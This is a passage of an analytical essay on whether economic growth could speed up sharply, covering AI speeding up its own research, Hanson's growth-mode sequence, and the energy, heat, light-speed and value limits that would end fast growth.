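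The estimate of 9% is probably too high, since people tend to overrate how much AI helps them and writing code is only part of research. In a survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. The threshold is also uncertain because it depends on rough estimates of two growth rates. Still, the calculation is the most direct evidence available, and it suggests that AI progress in 2026 still depends on more chips and more people.

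But the effect seems to be growing. In April 2026, an Anthropic model made better research decisions than human researchers in 64% of comparisons, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. In July, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for AI coding work had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues therefore don't rule out AI progress soon becoming self-sustaining.

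Even if AI sped up its own development, the acceleration might not last. Suppose that training a model involves two steps that use the same amount of computing, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if that step no longer needed any computing, the total would only halve. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that when research is already very fast, the time it takes to develop each new system limits how quickly the gains can build on one another, and that the rising difficulty of research can later end the acceleration. If each generation of AI takes months to develop, something other than new generations of AI would have to make the whole economy double every few weeks.

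Faster AI research also doesn't necessarily make the economy grow faster. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow skills that improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise output elsewhere. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. Programs can check an algorithm or a mathematical proof automatically, so AI could improve very quickly at such work but slowly at building houses or running hospitals.

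## Why repeated speed-ups must end

Nothing in Hanson's pattern implies that the next growth mode would be the last. If two or three past speed-ups are grounds for expecting another, the same argument will apply again after that one. Modes last a similar number of doublings, and doublings take far less time in each new mode, so each mode would be far shorter than the one before.

### Running the sequence forward

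Suppose every new mode lasts nine doublings and is 150 times as fast as the last. These are round numbers close to those in Hanson's CES fit. If we start from that fit's doubling time of 6.3 years for industry, the next five modes would look like this.

| New mode | Doubling time | Time for nine doublings | Output at the end, as a multiple of output at the start of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 days | 20 weeks | 512 |
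| Second | 2.5 hours | 22 hours | 260,000 |
| Third | 1 minute | 9 minutes | 130 million |
| Fourth | 0.4 seconds | 3.5 seconds | 69 billion |
| Fifth | 0.003 seconds | 0.02 seconds | 35 trillion |

The first new mode takes 138 days, and each later one takes 1/150 as long as the one before. The lengths form a geometric series, so even an infinite number of modes would take only

138 days / (1 − 1/150) = 139 days,

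or about 20 weeks. All the modes after the first fit into a single day.

Light takes 0.04 seconds to travel the diameter of the Earth. The fifth mode would begin and end before news of a sale could reach a buyer on the other side of the planet, and it is hard to see what world product would mean at that speed.

Roodman has pointed out that Hanson could have extended his logic beyond the next revolution. In Roodman's rough version, the revolution after that comes within days and brings a doubling time of seconds. The mode view then implies a singularity, a date at which output becomes infinite, as the hyperbolic curve does.

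Any constant speed-up factor above 1 gives a finite end date, though the date depends on the numbers chosen. With a starting doubling time of 15 years and a factor of 60, the series ends 2.3 years after the next mode begins. With a factor of 4, it ends after 45 years. If transitions were as slow as the one to industry, the 20 weeks would become about three years.

The date disappears only if the speed-ups shrink towards 1 quickly enough. In Hanson's sum of exponentials they shrink from 270 to 15 to 4. But a forecaster who relies on that decline cannot also use the large early speed-ups to predict the size of the next one.

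Hanson asks only about one more growth mode. That is a reasonable place to stop, but it means his pattern must fail at some point, and we can't tell from the pattern itself where that will be.

### Energy, heat and the speed of light

Even a single growth mode that doubles output every two weeks can't last long if energy use rises with output. The world uses about 18 terawatts, according to *Limits to economic growth*, a 2022 comment by the physicist Thomas Murphy in *Nature Physics*. Sunlight brings about 1,360 watts to each square metre facing the Sun at the top of the atmosphere, or 173,000 terawatts for the whole planet. That is 9,600 times present energy use, which would reach that level after 13 doublings. Multiplying the same 1,360 watts by the area in square metres of a sphere with a radius of 150 million kilometres, the Earth's distance from the Sun, gives the Sun's total output,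 which energy use would reach after 44 doublings.

| Energy use equals | Doublings from today | Doubling every two weeks | Doubling every month | Doubling every two years | Growth of 2.3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 13 | 6 months | 13 months | 26 years | 400 years |
| The Sun's whole output | 44 | 20 months | 3.7 years | 89 years | 1,300 years |
| The output of 100 billion stars | 81 | 3.1 years | 6.7 years | 160 years | 2,400 years |

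The last column follows Murphy, who uses 2.3% a year because it is close to the historical growth rate of energy use and amounts to a tenfold increase each century. He uses his dates to illustrate how absurd it is to extrapolate such growth, not as a prediction.

Energy use has grown more slowly than output, at roughly 2% a year compared with 3%. If that relationship held at much higher growth rates, output would double three times for every two doublings of energy use. After nine months instead of six, the fortnightly economy would need all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and after two and a half years it would need all the energy the Sun emits.

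Hanson reaches a similar conclusion. He imagines a "slow" next mode in which the economy doubles every two years, 20 times in all. That is more doublings than in any mode so far, but the mode would still end after 40 years. He doesn't know how many faster modes could follow, but thinks it very likely that the economy would reach fundamental physical limits "within a few decades at most". The table supports this for limits on Earth, but a two-year doubling time would allow nearly a century of growth before the economy reached the limit set by the Sun's whole output.

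Waste heat creates a second problem for an economy on Earth, because nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat. The planet settles at the temperature at which it radiates away as much energy as it receives. With Murphy's figures, that temperature in kelvin is

*T* = ((961 + *p*) / (4*σ*))^(1/4) + 33.

Here 961 is the absorbed sunlight and *p* is the waste heat, both in watts per square metre of the Earth's disc as seen from the Sun. The constant *σ*, 5.67 × 10^−8, relates temperature to radiation, and 33 is a rough allowance for greenhouse gases. At present *p* is about 0.14, so the formula gives 288 kelvin, or 15°C.

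If waste heat doubled every two weeks, *p* would reach 36 after 16 weeks, which would warm the Earth by 2.4°C. After 20 weeks the warming would be 9°C, and after 28 weeks water would boil at the surface. These are the temperatures the planet would eventually reach at each level of heat, since the oceans take time to warm. But a delay of a few months would make little difference with the heat doubling every two weeks.

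Solar panels on the ground add much less heat, because most of the sunlight they collect would have warmed the Earth anyway. But they can't supply more energy than the sunlight that arrives. Nuclear fusion could supply more, but it would reach the heat limit. An economy on Earth therefore faces a limit whichever source of energy it uses.

An economy could move into space, where heat is less of a problem, but it couldn't expand faster than light. After *t* years, an economy spreading at the speed of light has reached a sphere with a radius of *t* light-years and a volume of (4/3)π*t*³. That volume grows at a continuous rate of 3/*t*, which is 30% a year after ten years, 3% after a century and 0.3% after a thousand years. Any constant growth rate, however low, eventually exceeds 3/*t*.

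An economy that doubles every two weeks has a continuous growth rate of 1,800% a year. From the third month onwards, the volume of space within its reach grows more slowly than that. The nearest star other than the Sun is more than four light-years away, and output would double 110 times, a factor of about 10^33, before a ship could arrive. A comment on Hanson's 2009 Overcoming Bias post *Limits To Growth* suggests an even tighter limit, because a civilisation that exhausts everything behind its frontier can live only off the surface of its expanding sphere, which grows with the square of time.

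### Growth in value without more matter

The main reply is that world product measures value, and people can create more value without using more matter or energy. They can use resources more efficiently or make things that other people enjoy more.

Efficiency gains postpone the limits only briefly. A thousandfold gain offsets ten doublings of output, because 2^10 is 1,024. In an economy that doubles every two weeks, that would delay the limits by 20 weeks, and a millionfold gain would delay them by 40. Since about 1970, the energy used per dollar of output has fallen by about 1.1% a year, which halves it in 63 years. To keep total energy use flat in an economy that doubles every two weeks, people would have to halve the energy used per dollar every two weeks.

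Many familiar technologies can't improve another thousandfold. Murphy notes that electric motors already turn 80–90% of their energy into motion, and that the best lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit for white light. An economy that doubles every two weeks would use up a threefold gain in about three weeks.

Computing has far more room to improve. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* (2017) cites the physicist Seth Lloyd, who calculated what the laws of physics would allow a one-kilogram computer to do. Performance could rise by about 40 powers of ten over the computers of his day, which would take 250 years if it doubled every two years, or five years if it doubled every two weeks. The physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman found that such progress couldn't continue for more than 600 years, even with expansion into space at the speed of light.

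The economist Bryan Caplan thinks such calculations overlook virtual reality, which he expects to work within a century. He asks why growth of 1% or even 10% a year couldn't then continue forever in simulations. He argues that everyone could rule a simulated universe, which is impossible with the real one, and that few would care whether the simulation was accurate down to the microscopic level.

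In *Limits To Growth*, Hanson calculates that if the world economy kept doubling every 15 years for ten thousand years, it would grow by a factor of 10^200. The galaxy has roughly 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support 10^130 times today's economy, which serves about 10^10 people. Each atom would therefore support 10^140 people at today's standard of living, one person 10^140 times as well off, or something in between.

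Hanson thinks it is physically impossible to fit so many worthwhile lives into each atom, even with quantum computers. He illustrates the alternative, one very rich person, with a gamble. Suppose a person's satisfaction rises with the square root of their living standard, so that each extra dollar matters less. Someone at subsistence level can move to today's average, which is 20 times higher, for a satisfaction of √20, or about 4.5. Or they can roll 69 ten-sided dice and receive a living standard 10^140 times subsistence only if every die shows a one. The chance of that is 10^−69, but the satisfaction would be √(10^140), or 10^70. The gamble therefore gives an average satisfaction of about 10, which is more than 4.5, so they should take it. Hanson doubts that any experience could make a human choose this way.

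Caplan replied on the blog Econlib (2009) by imagining a universe with one person and one virtual reality machine, in which whatever the person thinks of happens. He asked why we shouldn't call that person's living standard infinitely higher than ours. Hanson answered on Overcoming Bias by asking what the person would give up for it. If playing god were infinitely valuable, they would trade half their income for an arbitrarily small chance of it, or for an arbitrarily small fraction of their life spent in the machine.

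Hanson's argument is stronger than Caplan's. Caplan shows that people could have everything they want, but satisfying endless wants need not yield endless value. As an Econlib reader pointed out, people would satisfy their most important wishes first, and the benefits from the rest might add up to a finite total, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on adds up to 2. In a Business Insider interview, *Futurist economist predicts permanent slowdown within one million years*, Hanson similarly argues that the number of possible designs for devices, algorithms and entertainments may be practically infinite, but the search for better ones should become astronomically slower.

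Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On* makes a version of the argument with lower growth. At 2% a year, output would grow by a factor of 3 × 10^70 in 8,200 years, and there would have to be several of today's world economies for every atom in the galaxy. Output would reach the same point in at most 20 years if it doubled every month, and in nine if it doubled every two weeks. A civilisation could reach only a handful of stars in nine years, so the solar system's roughly 10^57 atoms are a fairer comparison. Doubling every two weeks, the economy would pass one of today's world economies per atom in the solar system in just over seven years.

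In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky answers readers who thought that creativity could sustain growth despite the limited number of atoms. He imagines that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as a year of world output, and that a "perfect year" consists entirely of such seconds. If every atom in the galaxy were a person having a perfect year, total value would be about 3 × 10^78 times today's output. An economy growing at 2% a year would pass that level in 9,150 years, and one doubling every fortnight would pass it in ten. He concedes that he never meant this as a mathematical proof. He concludes that such an outcome would require people to discover how to arrange matter for the most value, and he expects that discovery to bring a rapid approach to the limit rather than thousands of years of steady growth.

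Critics can object that these arguments rest on intuition, and that a medieval farmer would have found today's economy just as absurd. Hanson uses the same reply to defend his own forecast, so he can't dismiss it. But the gap here is much larger. World product has doubled about 11 times since the year 1, a 2,000-fold increase in De Long's preferred series, and it would have to double more than 230 more times to reach the equivalent of today's world economy for every atom in the galaxy.

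Value can have a limit even though physics contains no constant for the most value that an atom can hold. A fixed amount of matter and energy in a fixed space can be in only a finite number of distinguishable states. Lloyd's kilogram, for example, could store at most 10^31 bits. If each state has a finite value, one of them is the best, and growth within that space has to stop there. We can't tell from this argument how valuable the best state would be, which is why the size of human enjoyment matters so much to Hanson's case.

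Murphy argues on economic grounds that the value of output can't grow forever. Suppose that physical output (food, energy and materials) stops growing when it makes up half the economy, while everything else grows fast enough to keep total growth at 2.3% a year. Physical output would fall to 5% of the economy after a century and 0.5% after two. In an economy that doubled every two weeks, the fall to 5% would take less than seven weeks. Murphy thinks the share can't keep falling because people can't do without these goods. If they became almost free, one person could buy up the whole supply and raise the price. He infers that when the share stops falling, total growth must stop too.

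The last step of Murphy's argument doesn't follow. If people always spent a quarter of their income on physical goods in fixed supply, and all other output grew by 2% a year, inflation-adjusted output would still grow by about 1.5%. Growth would fall to zero only if the share spent on physical goods kept rising towards 100%, which happens when other goods are poor substitutes for food and energy. Murphy may well be right that they are, but a minimum share for physical goods isn't enough to prove his conclusion. The case against endless growth in value is stronger when it rests on limits to what finite matter can do and what people can enjoy.

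### What infinity in a model means

A model that predicts infinite output must leave something out. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman suggests that one omission is the time innovation takes. His equations treat innovation as an endless series of tiny steps that spread around the world instantly. Real innovations come in larger steps, and people take time to adopt them. Any such delay keeps output finite, though it could still become enormous.

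Roodman also tests the effect of adding natural resources, another omission. His simulated economy starts in the Stone Age with many people, primitive technology and little capital. It keeps his usual feedback between output and investment, and adds a plentiful stock of natural resources that sunlight slowly increases and production uses up.

At first the extra resources help, and the economic explosion comes a thousand years earlier than it would without them. But the explosion uses up resources much faster than sunlight can replace them, so the stock plunges and output collapses.

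The simulation is an illustration, since Roodman didn't estimate its settings from data on real resources. He hopes it is unrealistic and notes that it leaves out how people would respond, for example by switching to cleaner energy. But it shows that the same equations can produce a long acceleration like the historical one without producing infinite output, so the simpler model's impossible ending isn't enough reason to reject accelerating growth as an account of the past.

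*The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report, found a similar pattern in models of population, farming, industry, resources and pollution. As Murphy recounts, most of its scenarios ended in a large collapse before 2100. The collapses occurred because damage from pollution or depletion appeared only decades after the activity that caused it, when the economy had already grown past what it could sustain. The report presented these scenarios as explorations rather than predictions, and economists attacked it heavily.

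Delay is much more dangerous in a fast economy, whatever one thinks of those scenarios. If a warning arrives six months late, an economy growing 3% a year will be 1.5% larger by then, while one that doubles every two weeks will be about 8,000 times as large.

Roodman also quotes Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who interpret singularities as signs of change that "are not present in reality but foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". They compare this change to a phase transition, such as water turning to steam. A formula for how quickly a kettle warms works well until the water boils, then fails because it doesn't account for boiling.

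If a curve has fitted well until now, it is sensible to treat its date of infinite output as a rough guide to when it must stop working. The curve gives no information about what comes afterwards, which could be a plateau, a collapse or slower growth of some new kind. A curve can also stop working long before that date, as the population curve from 1960 did.

### Whether the limits rule out a faster mode

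The physical limits are strong evidence that growth must eventually stop, or at least become extremely slow, but they are almost no evidence against a faster growth mode coming first.

In Hanson's fits, the earlier growth modes lasted about nine doublings or fewer. Nine more doublings would multiply output by 512. If energy use rose in proportion, it would reach about 9,200 terawatts, or 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The planet therefore receives enough energy for one more mode of the usual length, even without any gain in efficiency. If the energy came from fusion, though, the heat would be a serious problem, eventually warming the planet by nearly 5°C.

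A second new mode would bring the total to 18 doublings and need far more energy than all the sunlight reaching the Earth, so most production would have to be in space. By the end of the fourth new mode, the economy would need solar collectors nearly two light-minutes across at the Earth's distance from the Sun, and output would double every 0.4 seconds. Neither signals nor the materials to enlarge the collectors could cross them in that time. Energy needs and the speed of light therefore end the sequence by the fourth new mode, and it probably ends sooner because factories would have to copy themselves in a minute.

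The limits don't show that the fastest growth is still to come, either. At present rates, the economy has centuries before it would need all the sunlight reaching the Earth, which is enough time for another speed-up or a long decline in growth. Growth may already have peaked, and the Center on Long-Term Risk considers it overconfident to put the probability of faster future growth above 90%. In the same essay, the Center calculates that if Hanson's mode with a 15-day doubling time arrived, growth that would now take 10,000 years would take less than a century. That is too cautious, since cutting the doubling time from 15 years to 15 days makes growth 365 times as fast, and the 10,000 years would shrink to about 27.

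Karnofsky says present growth could end in stagnation, explosion or collapse, and the limits are compatible with all three. He writes in *A note on historical economic growth* that an explosion would soon reach the limits whether history is a series of growth modes, as Hanson argues, or one long acceleration, though it might take somewhat longer on Hanson's view.

The limits mean that fortnightly doubling could not last long. A mode that doubled output every 15 days would complete nine doublings within 20 weeks, giving people less time to adapt than a government usually takes to pass a budget. A mode that doubled output every two years would take 18 years to grow as much.
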